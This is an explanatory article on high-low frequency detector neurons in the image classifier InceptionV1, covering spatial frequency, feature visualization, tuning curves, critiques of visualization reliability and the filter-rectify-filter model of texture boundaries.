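# High- and Low-Frequency Detector Neurons in Vision Models

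## What is spatial frequency, and how does an image classifier begin to process a picture?

High-low frequency detectors are artificial neurons that respond where a finely patterned part of a picture meets a smooth or coarsely patterned part. They occur inside image classifiers, which are programs that name an object in a photograph. Engineers don't design these neurons. They train a classifier by adjusting millions of numerical weights until its answers match the labels people gave the photographs, and the detectors form in the process. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described them under that name in *Zoom In*, which reported finding them in the classifier InceptionV1. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) covers fifteen of them in detail.

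Both works belong to interpretability research, which tries to find out what a trained network computes by examining its parts. When Olah and colleagues wrote, many researchers took it for granted that single neurons stand for recognisable things such as edges, wheels or ears. Others argued that networks rely mostly on texture and imperceptible patterns, and that their colleagues had misread the neurons that look meaningful. Frequency detectors are a useful case for this debate because spatial frequency, unlike "wheel", is a physical quantity. An experimenter can set it to any value and record how the neuron responds.

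### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that a pattern completes per unit of distance. The simplest pattern to measure it on is a grating, a field of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. In the notation of the textbook chapter *Transform domain*, the brightness at position x is

I(x) = sin(2πfx + φ),

where f is the spatial frequency and φ, the phase, slides the stripes sideways without changing their width.

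InceptionV1 takes in pictures 224 pixels wide. If the stripes of a grating repeat every 8 pixels, the picture holds 224 / 8 = 28 cycles, and the frequency is 1/8 = 0.125 cycles per pixel. The highest possible frequency is 0.5 cycles per pixel, or 112 cycles per picture, because a cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark one. Brown University's lecture slides *Thinking In Frequency Part 2* (2019) give the general limit, called the Nyquist frequency, as half the sampling rate, which is one sample per pixel in a digital picture.

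Every photograph is a sum of sinusoidal gratings, and the Fourier transform calculates how much of each frequency the image contains. *Notes on Fourier Analysis* (Fleet and Jepson, 2005) describes this as decomposing the image into weighted sinusoidal signals. In a two-dimensional picture, the waves also run in different directions. An overcast sky consists almost entirely of low-frequency waves, whereas gravel needs many high-frequency ones. Sharp edges also need high frequencies. In the University of Illinois slides *Thinking in Frequency* (2012), a sharp horizontal edge appears as strong vertical frequencies. High-frequency content can therefore come from detail that isn't striped, such as fur, print and wire mesh. Blurring a picture removes this content.

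The Fourier transform covers the whole picture at once, which makes it poorly suited to locating a change of texture. Each wave has a magnitude, which is how much of it there is, and a phase, which encodes position only indirectly. If a picture has narrow vertical stripes on its left half and broad ones on its right, flipping it left to right changes only the phases and leaves the magnitude at every frequency the same. Finding where fine detail stops requires measuring small patches separately, and the early layers of an image classifier do something close to this.

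### From pixels to neurons

A neuron in such a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Setting negative sums to zero is called rectification, or ReLU. Inputs with positive weights excite the neuron, and inputs with negative weights inhibit it. In a convolutional network, the inputs come from a small patch, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the picture. This operation, called convolution, produces a map with one response per position. Because the whole map comes from one set of weights, researchers treat it as one neuron, also called a "unit" or "channel".

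Even three weights are enough to favour one kind of frequency. Slide the weights −1, 2, −1 along a row of pixels. On uniform brightness the products cancel and the output is zero, while on pixels that alternate between light and dark they reinforce one another. The weights 1, 2, 1 have the opposite preference. For gratings whose brightness swings between −1 and 1, the largest outputs before rectification are 2 − 2cos(2πf) for the first set of weights and 2 + 2cos(2πf) for the second:

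| Width of one cycle (pixels) | Cycles per 224-pixel picture | Cycles per pixel | Output of −1, 2, −1 | Output of 1, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7 | 0.031 | 0.04 | 3.96 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.125 | 0.59 | 3.41 |
| 4 | 56 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 112 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |

Rectification keeps a filter's response to fine texture from averaging out to zero. On the finest grating, the first filter outputs 4, −4, 4, −4 along the row, which averages to zero, the same as for a blank wall. After rectification, the row is 4, 0, 4, 0 and averages 2. A later neuron that adds up the rectified values over a patch can therefore respond to fine texture wherever the individual stripes fall.

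A layer is a set of neurons that all take their input from the layer before. With each layer the receptive field grows, that is, the patch of the original picture that can affect a neuron's response at one position. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width from two numbers per layer, the width k of the patch of weights and the step s by which that patch moves:

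r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)s₁ + (k₃ − 1)s₁s₂ + …

Two layers with patches three wide and steps of one give a receptive field 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels wide. If the first layer moves in steps of two, the receptive field is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pixels wide. In AlexNet, an older and simpler classifier than InceptionV1, neurons in the second convolutional layer have receptive fields at most 51 pixels wide. A neuron cannot compare two textures unless its receptive field covers enough of both, so one would expect such comparisons to begin a few layers into a network.

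### The first layers of InceptionV1

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the 22-layer network, also known as GoogLeNet, which set a new state of the art in that year's contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its first five layers are named conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b. The "mixed" layers are Inception modules. *A Non-Technical Survey on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2018) explains that an Inception module runs several convolutions with different receptive fields in parallel and merges their outputs into a single layer, which lets one layer respond to patterns of several sizes.

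In 2020, Olah's group at OpenAI sorted all 1,056 neurons in these five layers into families. For each neuron, the group looked at the images that activate it most, its incoming weights from the previous layer, and its outgoing weights to the next layer.

In conv2d0 two families account for 85% of the filters, according to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary of the survey. One consists of colour-contrast detectors, which respond where one colour meets a roughly complementary one. The other consists of Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a grating that fades out with distance from its centre:

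G(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πfx′ + φ),

where x′ is distance measured across the stripes and σ sets how quickly they fade. It amounts to one wave of the Fourier transform cut down to a small patch, and it responds to one orientation and one band of frequencies at one place.

Olah and colleagues describe it as widely accepted that vision models trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in their first layer. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found "simple cells", which fire for an edge or bar at a particular orientation and position. Gabor functions have become a standard model of these cells, according to *Neuroscientific Basis for Convolutional Networks*, a set of notes on a deep-learning textbook. InceptionV1's Gabor filters are messier than those of other networks. The OpenAI group guessed that the training signal had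 reached the first layers only weakly, because the network predates several techniques that now make deep networks easier to train.

Hubel and Wiesel also described "complex cells", which respond to an oriented edge regardless of which side is dark and tolerate small shifts in its position. In the textbook account, a complex cell pools several simple cells that share an orientation and a frequency but differ in phase. The layer conv2d1 contains similar neurons. Its patches of weights are a single position wide, so it can only recombine conv2d0's outputs at each position. Most Gabor filters in conv2d0 come in pairs, each the negative of the other. Rectification sets one member of the pair to zero wherever the other is active, so a neuron that adds the two measures the strength of the match but not its sign. The OpenAI group named these neurons "complex Gabors". They still respond to a preferred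 orientation but lose much of the information about exact position and about light and dark.

In conv2d2, the patches widen to three by three positions, so the network can begin to combine earlier responses according to where they occur. About a quarter of the neurons respond more strongly to a single long line than to a Gabor pattern. Others respond to tiny curves or corners, and one responds to a very small circle. A larger share of neurons than in earlier layers responds to texture, including some for high-frequency texture and others for low-frequency texture. A handful respond to different textures on the two sides of their receptive fields.

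The variety of neurons increases sharply in mixed3a, where the survey lists curve detectors, small-circle and triangle detectors, neurons that respond to the absence of colour, and high-low frequency detectors. Curve detectors were not very surprising, because physiologists had already reported them in animal visual cortex and it is easy to see how a chain of short edges makes a curve. The group had not expected the high-low frequency detectors. Neurons that signal the boundaries of objects appear one layer later, in mixed3b.

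The families are working categories. The group suspected that some of them are "real" and described many others as conveniences. It devoted whole articles to some neurons but spent only a few minutes on many others. A catalogue of single neurons also leaves things out, because some neurons respond to several unrelated things and some features may be spread over many neurons. Gorton (2024) studied the same five layers with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a sum of learned directions, and found that at least some neurons that had previously resisted interpretation help to represent interpretable features. The family names are best read as descriptions of what certain neurons mainly do, not as a complete inventory of what the layers compute.

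### One band, or a change between bands

Simple and complex cells respond to edges in brightness, as the neuroscientist Andreas Tolias points out in Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains*. But a filter that compares average brightness on the two sides of a border can miss an edge between two textures. For example, it gives no response where a patch of fine black-and-white checks meets plain grey of the same average brightness.

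Neurons that prefer some textures to others were already known in animals. Oleskiw, Lieber and colleagues, in *A Two-Layer Model Explains Higher-Order Feature Selectivity of V2 Neurons*, write that in monkeys, neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, each respond to a local orientation and spatial frequency, while neurons in the next area, V2, respond selectively to the structure of natural textures. The closest earlier work on artificial networks came out a few months before *Zoom In*. Entezari and Bair (2019), in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, tested whether AlexNet contains neurons that prefer blurred images, as some neurons in the monkey's visual cortex do. They showed the network 362 simple shapes, each at seven levels of blur. They then searched about 36 million patches of photographs for those that most excited or most suppressed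 each of the 256 neurons in its second convolutional layer.

Neuron 118 responded most strongly at a moderate level of blur. The photographic patches that excited it most were out of focus across the entire receptive field, and regular, fine texture suppressed it most. Neuron 41 also passed the blur test, but the patches that excited it most were blurry or blank at the lower left and finely textured at the upper right. Patches with the reverse arrangement suppressed it most. Entezari and Bair called neurons of this second type "blur-contrast boundary" units, and the description fits what Olah and colleagues would soon call high-low frequency detectors.

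The blur test was a poor way to find boundary units. Blurring a whole shape raises the response from the half of the receptive field that prefers blur and lowers it from the half that prefers detail, and the two effects can offset each other. Of the seven neurons in the layer that met the strictest criterion for blur preference, only neuron 41 was a boundary unit. When Entezari and Bair instead inspected the preferred patches of all 256 neurons by eye, they judged 36 (14%) to be mainly boundary units and another 16 to be secondarily boundary units. They acknowledged that these counts are subjective, and a stricter definition could change them.

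InceptionV1 has both kinds of neuron, mostly in successive layers. The texture neurons of conv2d2 respond most strongly to one band of frequencies, high or low, while the high-low frequency detectors of mixed3a respond to a change of frequency across space. The two kinds behave differently when a picture that is fine on the left and coarse on the right has its halves swapped. The receptive field still contains the same amount of each frequency, so a neuron tuned to one band responds much as before, but a high-low frequency detector that fired strongly for the original stops firing.

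## What do high-low frequency detectors respond to, and how is that measured?

Swapping the halves of a picture would distinguish a high-low frequency detector from a neuron tuned to one frequency band, but only experiments on actual neurons can show that such detectors exist. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, which Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Chris Olah published in the online journal Distill in January 2021, reports fifteen of them in mixed3a. They differ in which side of the receptive field must be finely patterned. Schubert and his colleagues tested the neurons by synthesising images that excite them as strongly as possible, collecting the photographs that most excite one of the neurons, and drawing artificial patterns whose properties they could set exactly.

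### Images synthesised to excite one neuron

Feature visualization relies on the fact that a network is a differentiable function. Starting from random noise, a program calculates for every pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the neuron's response, shifts all the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. If a(x) is the response to image x and η is a small step size, each step is

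x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used 2,560 optimisation steps for a typical image. The optimisation can maximise a neuron's response at a single position or its average response over the whole map. The paper's appendix explains that in mixed3a, the whole-map version tiles the picture with small repeated patches because each position has only a small receptive field.

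The synthetic images for the high-low frequency detectors all had fine texture on one side and a smooth or coarse area on the other. The fine side contained only greens and magentas, possibly because some of the earlier neurons that feed the detectors respond slightly to those colours. Schubert and colleagues argue that such images establish a causal link, since every pixel that differs from the initial noise was changed because doing so raised the response. With photographs, the cause can be unclear. A neuron that fires for sharp objects in front of blurred backgrounds might be responding to the change in frequency or to an accompanying difference in brightness. The argument holds for the finished synthetic image, but it doesn't establish how the neuron responds to other images.

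A single synthetic image can also mislead, because a neuron may respond strongly to several things and optimisation usually finds only one. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of a neuron in mixed4a, a later layer, for which ordinary optimisation produced something like the top of a dog's head. Optimising several images together, with a reward for differences between them, produced some images without eyes, and the images mostly had the texture of fur in common. Photographs supported this interpretation, including one that excited the neuron and showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

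The reward for differences is called a diversity term. For each image the program computes a Gram matrix, a table with one entry for every pair of neurons i and j in a layer:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ rᵢ(x, y) · rⱼ(x, y), summed over all positions (x, y),

where rᵢ(x, y) is the response of neuron i at that position. An entry is large when the two neurons fire strongly in the same places. The diversity term is minus the sum of the cosine similarities between the Gram matrices of all pairs of images, so it increases as the matrices become less alike. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, used a similar search on the classifier VGG-19. In its early layers they found some neurons whose response hardly changes when the phase of a pattern shifts.

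Schubert's group generated a batch of images for detector 136 in mixed3a, using a diversity term to make the images differ. Every image still had a fine side and a coarse side. Other patterns formed along the border between the two sides, but the group thought these patterns probably lay outside the part of the receptive field that matters. The group was "reasonably confident" that sensitivity to other patterns would have shown up.

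That confidence is better justified for texture than for layout. A Gram matrix sums over all positions, so it records which textures an image contains but not where they are, and swapping the two halves of a picture barely changes it. A diversity term based on Gram matrices therefore encourages new textures but hardly any new arrangements. If a detector also fired for the reversed arrangement, this method might not have shown it.

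Spatial frequency is hard to judge from a synthetic image because the optimisation that produces the image also alters its frequencies. Without constraints, optimisation fills the image with fine, meaningless noise. *Feature Visualization* traces part of this noise to layers that skip or pool positions, which introduce checkerboard patterns into the gradients. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or blurring the image at every step suppresses the noise, but also discourages real fine detail such as edges. The fineness of the texture in a visualization is therefore a poor estimate of the frequency a neuron responds to most strongly. The arrangement of high frequencies on one side and low frequencies on the other is more reliable, since noise or smoothing from the method should affect both sides alike.

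### Photographs that excite the neuron most

For the second test, Schubert's group searched ImageNet's training photographs for the positions where mixed3a 136 responded most strongly, and cropped around each one. Many crops show a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as the latticework of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, or the rubber dots on the pointing stick of a ThinkPad laptop. Others show the brushed-metal casing of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark.

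The neuron responds to a change of frequency even without an object boundary. It fires for the MP3 player, whose casing and screen belong to the same object, and for the watermark, which lies on top of a photograph without marking where anything in the scene ends. Schubert and colleagues conclude that high-low frequency detectors differ from boundary detectors, which combine frequency change with other cues such as edges and colour contrast.

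Fully separating the response to frequency changes from the response to boundaries would also require testing a boundary without a change of frequency, such as the edge of a smooth red ball in front of a smooth blue wall. If mixed3a 136 did not respond at that edge, we could say that it does not respond to boundaries as such. A collection of the images that activate the neuron most strongly cannot settle this, because it leaves out every image that activates it weakly or not at all.

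The crops come from ordinary photographs, where an object in focus often differs from its background in brightness and colour as well as sharpness. The crops are varied enough that mixed3a 136 is unlikely to depend on any one kind of object, but testing whether a difference in frequency is enough to activate it requires images in which only frequency varies.

### Artificial patterns with a border

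Schubert's group did this with drawn images that have a high-frequency pattern on one side of a border and a low-frequency pattern on the other. For a straight border through the centre, one can write such an image as

I(x, y) = a pattern of frequency f₁ where x cos θ + y sin θ > 0, and of frequency f₂ elsewhere.

The group varied the orientation θ and the ratio f₁/f₂, and recorded each detector's response to the combinations. A ratio of 1 serves as a control, because the border disappears and the picture contains a single uniform texture.

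The two-sided picture is rotated through a full 360° because turning it by 180° swaps its fine and coarse sides, whereas a plain grating looks the same after 180° apart from a shift of the stripes. Comparing a neuron's responses before and after this swap distinguishes a high-low frequency detector from a neuron tuned to one band, which the diversity term hardly tests.

Each detector responded clearly to only a limited range of orientations, and together they covered the whole circle. The researchers also varied the ratio between the two frequencies, which let them check that the orientation preference didn't depend on one particular pair. The article plots the responses but doesn't give numbers for the width of the preferred range or the smallest ratio that makes a detector fire.

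Drawn patterns can also provoke unusual responses. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested another family of InceptionV1 neurons with simple drawings of curves. Some drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Barely perceptible changes in a curve's orientation or bend shifted the response by several standard deviations. The article describes this fragility as a general problem across neuron families. A tuning curve that samples orientation coarsely could miss such jumps.

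### Measuring the frequency preference of one neuron

Tuning curves come from neuroscience. Physiologists measure which frequencies a cell responds to most strongly by presenting gratings of fixed orientation and contrast and varying the frequency, as *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) describes. Researchers have adapted this procedure to artificial neurons.

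Contrast has to stay fixed because it changes the response too. Before rectification, a first-layer filter doubles its response when the contrast doubles, so a strong grating of the wrong frequency can excite it as much as a faint one of the right frequency. Orientation can also confuse the result: a neuron that prefers vertical stripes would seem indifferent to every frequency if the experimenter showed it only horizontal ones. Tariq, Tursun and colleagues (2018), in *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?*, avoided this with radially symmetric gratings, which look like the rings around a stone dropped in water. One can write their brightness as

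I(r) = c · sin(2πfr + φ),

where r is the distance from the centre and c the contrast. The rings contain every orientation.

The alternative is to test many orientations separately. *IRIS* (2026), a study of vision transformers (networks that divide a picture into square patches), combines 36 orientations, four phases and five frequencies into 720 gratings. It keeps the highest frequency below the Nyquist limit for the patches, because a finer grating would produce a false coarse pattern.

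The next step is to reduce the neuron's map of responses to one number. Tariq and colleagues took the spatial mean,

ā(f) = (1/HW) · Σ a(x, y),

where H and W are the height and width of the map. For a filter in the first layer it's easy to see why this works. If the filter turns a grating into a wave of amplitude A, the rectified wave averages about A/π wherever the stripes fall. The mean therefore follows the filter's sensitivity to the frequency and ignores the phase.

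Plotting ā(f) against f gives the tuning curve, which peaks at the preferred frequency. The bandwidth is the distance between the two frequencies at which the response falls to half the peak, usually measured in octaves (doublings of frequency). For example, a Gabor filter whose stripes repeat every 8 pixels and whose envelope has σ = 4 pixels, tested with gratings at its preferred orientation, responds most at 0.125 cycles per pixel, or 28 cycles across a 224-pixel image. Its response falls to half at about 0.078 and 0.172 cycles per pixel, so the bandwidth is log₂(0.172/0.078), or about 1.1 octaves. A wider envelope would reduce the bandwidth.

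Researchers find the peak in different ways. *Recurrent networks improve neural response prediction* (2021) tests gratings from 0 to 15 cycles per image in steps of one and chooses the best for each neuron. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) fits a seven-parameter curve, the difference of two bell curves on a logarithmic frequency scale, and takes the frequency at its maximum, which can fall between the sampled frequencies.

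This procedure suits neurons that prefer one frequency band, but it would fail on high-low frequency detectors. A uniform grating puts the same frequency on both sides of the receptive field. A frequency that excites the detector on one side inhibits it on the other, so the two effects should largely cancel, and a detector that is highly sensitive to frequency could have a weak, flat tuning curve. Averaging over the map would be unhelpful even for an image with high frequencies on one side and low frequencies on the other, because only positions near the border respond. Schubert's group did use single-frequency patterns to test the two sets of earlier neurons that feed the detectors, and found that one set prefers high frequencies and the other low.

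### What grating tests found in trained classifiers

Tariq and colleagues tested single channels in several pre-trained classifiers, including VGG-16, AlexNet, ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet. Engineers who train networks to sharpen or restore pictures often judge the output by its effect on the neurons of an existing image classifier, because this agrees with human opinion better than comparing pixels does. The group wanted to know which neurons are responsible for that agreement.

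It gave each channel a frequency score,

μ₁ = Σ CSF(f) · |∂ā/∂f|, summed over the tested frequencies.

The contrast sensitivity function (CSF) describes how well people see faint gratings at each frequency, and typically peaks between 6 and 8 cycles per degree of visual angle. A channel scores highly if its response changes steeply at the frequencies where human vision is most sensitive. An orientation score, μ₂, is the sum of the squared differences between the channel's response at each orientation and its largest response. The group divided each score by its total over the layer, multiplied the two results, and ranked the channels by the product.

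Channels in the same layer differed considerably. High-ranking channels agreed better with human judgments of picture quality than low-ranking ones did, and a small set of them could outperform the whole layer. On photographs with several distortions at once, the best 10% of channels from one layer of AlexNet agreed with human ratings more closely than LPIPS, a quality measure trained on human judgments. LPIPS did better on the kinds of test it was trained for. When Tariq and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the selected channels, the high-ranking ones preserved medium frequencies and differences between light and dark, while the lowest-ranking ones preserved more of the colour.

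These results show that frequency tuning varies from neuron to neuron in ordinary classifiers and that the variation has consequences, but the study doesn't report a peak and bandwidth for each neuron. The score μ₁ measures how steep the tuning curve is, not where it peaks, so a neuron whose response rises through the medium frequencies can score the same as one whose response falls. μ₁ also depends on scale, so doubling all of a channel's outputs doubles μ₁ without changing which frequencies the channel prefers.

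### Reading frequency from the weights

Measuring a first-layer neuron's filter doesn't require gratings. Its weights apply directly to pixels, so the magnitude of their Fourier transform at each frequency is the filter's sensitivity to that frequency. For the weights −1, 2, −1, this is 2 − 2cos(2πf), the same formula the gratings gave.

The spatial spectrum of a neuron's weights reveals its frequency preference only in the first layer, because weights in later layers apply to the responses of other neurons instead of to pixels. For example, the complex Gabors in InceptionV1's second layer, conv2d1, have frequency preferences that their weights don't reveal. Each patch of weights in that layer is one position wide, and the spatial spectrum of a single number is the same at all frequencies.

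Multiplying the spectra of successive layers would give a neuron's frequency response if the network were linear, but rectification changes which frequencies are present. Suppose a neuron applies the weights 1, 2, 1 to the rectified output of a filter with weights −1, 2, −1. The table compares the product of the two spectra with the neuron's actual average response to gratings that range from −1 to 1 and peak on a pixel.

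| Width of one cycle (pixels) | Product of the two spectra | Average response of the two-layer neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 |

The product predicts no response to the finest grating, but that grating excites the neuron most. After rectification, the first filter's output for the grating is 4, 0, 4, 0, which the weights 1, 2, 1 turn into a constant 8. The second set of weights favours low frequencies, but it detects fine texture here. Beyond the first layer, researchers therefore have to measure frequency preference with stimuli or trace the computation through the earlier neurons.

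### How reliable is feature visualization?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether synthetic images help people predict how a neuron in InceptionV1 will respond. Participants saw images that strongly excite a neuron alongside images that strongly suppress it, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it. With synthetic images they chose correctly 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs instead, they were correct 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, accuracy was 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Photographs were better in most layers, and hand-picked neurons were not significantly easier to predict than random ones.

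Borowski and colleagues defend testing people on photographs, which may seem to give photographs an unfair advantage as explanations, on the grounds that an explanation is meant to account for a neuron's response to natural input. They also acknowledge that the two photographs in each test came from opposite extremes of the neuron's range, which made the task as easy as possible. Predicting the response to two ordinary pictures could be much harder with either kind of help.

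*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested the claim that visualizations reveal causes by asking people to predict how covering part of a photograph would change a neuron's response. People were right 68% of the time with synthetic images and 60% of the time with no help. Simpler aids worked about as well as the synthetic images. This result suggests that people learn less about causes from looking at a synthetic image than the argument of Schubert's group might lead one to expect, but it doesn't refute that argument, which concerns how the optimisation produces an image.

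In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that visualizations can completely misrepresent what a neuron responds to. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. Depending on the classifier's output, one of two signals falls below zero and rectification removes it. A neuron wired this way can respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization shows a doughnut. Doing this to the whole last layer reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

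Geirhos and colleagues' experiment on an unaltered network is more relevant here, because no one is known to have tampered with the frequency detectors. For each class of object, they compared the neurons activated by photographs with those activated by the class's synthetic image. They set the similarity between photographs of the same class at 1 and between photographs of different classes at 0. Through roughly the first two-thirds of InceptionV1's layers, the similarity between synthetic images and photographs of their own class was close to 0.

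The synthetic images in that comparison were all optimised for neurons in the last layer. An image optimised for "airplane" can activate its neuron through many different paths in the earlier layers. A neuron in mixed3a has only a few layers before it, which leaves fewer such paths, but one would have to repeat the comparison on mixed3a to be sure.

Geirhos and colleagues also raise a mathematical objection to feature visualization that applies to neurons in any layer. At best, the method finds the images that activate a neuron most and least. Two neurons can share both extremes and still respond differently to every other image. The researchers proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting responses to other images from these two extremes is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the middle of the range. They recommend feature visualization for exploring a network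 but not for confirming a hypothesis, and advise combining it with photographs from the dataset, although an adversary could manipulate those too.

Newer methods produce better images, but this objection still applies. *VITAL* (2025) reports higher average scores than traditional feature visualization on 90 intermediate neurons. One of the scores is a neuron's mean response to the synthetic images minus its mean response to control images. A high value confirms that the images excite the neuron, but this again describes only the top of its response range.

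For the high-low frequency detectors, the crops and tuning curves address much of the criticism. Borowski's participants did best with natural photographs, and for mixed3a 136 the photographs support the same description as the synthetic images. The tuning curves show the orientations at which a detector doesn't fire as well as those at which it does, so they don't rely on maxima. But they use drawn patterns, which are no more natural than optimised images, so both tests could be misleading if InceptionV1 handles unnatural input differently. The crops are natural but show only extreme responses. None of the three tests shows how the detectors respond to ordinary photographs at moderate strength, where most of a neuron's activity probably lies.

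### How complete is the description?

Cammarata and colleagues had examined that middle range for a curve detector in mixed3b. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases across the dataset, usually weakly. Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way, without seeing the neuron's responses. Strong responses matched the curve labels well. Many of the pictures with weak responses were ones in which he had seen no curve, although a closer look at some of them revealed subtle curves. When the group weighted each response by its size, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

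*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports no comparable count for any of its fifteen neurons, so a detector might have a second, weaker preference that does not appear in its synthetic images or its strongest crops. The study also did not systematically vary colour, brightness or type of texture. The crops suggest that the detectors tolerate a wide range of textures, but the greens and magentas in the synthetic images are a reason to test colour separately.

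The study also gives no numerical criterion for membership of the family. Its authors recognised the fifteen neurons by examining them, and a neuron with a weak or untidy preference could fall on either side of the line. One simple criterion would compare a neuron's response R at its best orientation with its response R′ after half a turn:

D = (R − R′) / (R + R′).

D is 1 for a neuron that fires for only one arrangement and 0 for a neuron that responds to texture regardless of side. D would also need a second test to exclude ordinary edge detectors, such as checking that the response disappears when both sides have the same frequency. Without a threshold on a measure like this, one cannot directly compare the fifteen detectors in mixed3a with the 36 boundary units that Entezari and Bair picked out by eye in AlexNet.

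The count also depends on looking at single neurons. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors that are not visible in any one neuron, even though Cammarata's group had already studied that family closely. The same could be true of frequency detectors, so mixed3a may represent more directions of frequency change than its fifteen neurons do individually.

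## How does the network compute a change in spatial frequency?

We can learn how a high-low frequency detector computes its response by reading its weights and those of the neurons that feed into it. Stimuli only show what it responds to. The calculation takes several layers. A single weighted sum of pixels could not replace it, because no choice of weights would let such a sum reliably signal a difference in frequency.

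### Why one linear filter is not enough

A weighted sum of pixels is a linear filter, and its response to a grating depends on where the stripes fall:

R(φ) = A(f) · sin(φ + ψ),

where A(f) is the filter's sensitivity to the frequency f, φ is the phase of the grating, and ψ is a constant for that filter and frequency. As the stripes slide sideways through a full cycle, R goes as far below zero as above it. Its average over all phases is therefore zero at every frequency.

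The same is true of a picture with frequency f₁ on the left and f₂ on the right, because the response is the sum of two such waves, one from each half of the filter, and both average zero. Swapping f₁ and f₂ may change the response's amplitude, but its average stays at zero. Turning the picture into its photographic negative causes the same problem, because the filter's response changes sign even though the fine and coarse areas stay where they were.

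Landy and Graham's *Visual Perception of Texture* gives the example of a herd of zebras. Where one zebra overlaps another, the border has black against white in some places, white against black in others, and the same color on both sides elsewhere. The average brightness is the same on both sides, but people still see a continuous outline, which a purely linear mechanism could not detect.

Rectification turns a difference in frequency into a difference in average response. For example, when the filter −1, 2, −1 is applied to a row of pixels with a 2-pixel grating on the left half and a 32-pixel grating on the right half, its rectified outputs average 2 on the left and about 0.01 on the right. A second filter that subtracts the right average from the left gives about 1.99 for this row and about −1.99 for its mirror image.

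The rectification has to come between the two filters because, as Landy and Graham point out, two linear filters in a row are indistinguishable from one. A first-layer neuron rectifies its output only after summing its weighted inputs. If its weights formed fine stripes on the left and broad stripes on the right, it would fire when the stripes in the picture lined up with its weights and stop firing when they shifted by half a cycle. It would therefore be unreliable for fur or gravel, where the details can fall anywhere.

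### The filter-rectify-filter model

Researchers studying human vision faced this problem long before anyone described frequency detectors in classifiers, and they usually solve it with the filter-rectify-filter model. Landy and Graham illustrate the model with a border between two textures of different orientation. A small vertical filter responds positively when centred on a vertical texture element and negatively when just beside one. Its average response is the same on both sides of the border, but varies more where the elements are vertical. Rectification turns this greater variation into a higher average. A larger filter then compares the two sides, and its response peaks at the border. Chubb and Landy nicknamed this the "back pocket model" in 1991 because texture researchers kept pulling it out to explain new phenomena.

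The model applies to differences in frequency as well as orientation. According to Hallum and Movshon (2014), it can explain how people see a border between textures that have the same orientation but different frequency content. Frequency also accounts for some effects that earlier theories attributed to shape. For example, people effortlessly see a patch of X's against a background of L's, and Béla Julesz explained such cases by features like line crossings. Landy and Graham report that in 1988 Bergen and Adelson enlarged the X's until both letters had roughly the same dominant frequency. The patch then became hard to see, even though the X's still had line crossings.

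InceptionV1 has a counterpart for each stage:

| Stage | Models of human vision | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small filters | Filters tuned to orientation and frequency | Gabor filters in conv2d0, combined into texture neurons by conv2d2 |
| Rectification | Removing negative values, taking absolute values or squaring | ReLU |
| Larger filter | Compares neighbouring regions | Weights from conv2d2 to mixed3a |

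The network rectifies more often than the basic model, because every layer up to conv2d2 ends in a ReLU. It also learns all its filters, whereas many texture models use fixed ones. DiMattina and Baker (2019), in *Modeling second-order boundary perception*, used a model closer to the network. It is a small neural network with fixed Gabor filters in its first stage, but it learns the weights of its second stage from people's answers.

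In the experiment, observers saw a texture with higher contrast on one side of a diagonal border and judged which way the border leaned. The second-stage weights that best predicted their answers were roughly constant on each side of the border, with a step between the two sides. This suggests that people used the whole of both regions. When the task was to detect a tilt of 6 or 7 degrees from vertical, they relied more on the area close to the border. Because the experiment was based on the filter-rectify-filter model, it is better evidence about the shape of the second filter than about whether the model is right.

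DiMattina and Baker's model also differs from InceptionV1 in that it takes the absolute value of the second filter's output and raises it to a power, so a border produces the same response whichever side has the higher contrast. InceptionV1 sets negative values to zero instead, so a neuron in mixed3a can respond to one arrangement but not to its mirror image. This gives a high-low frequency detector its polarity.

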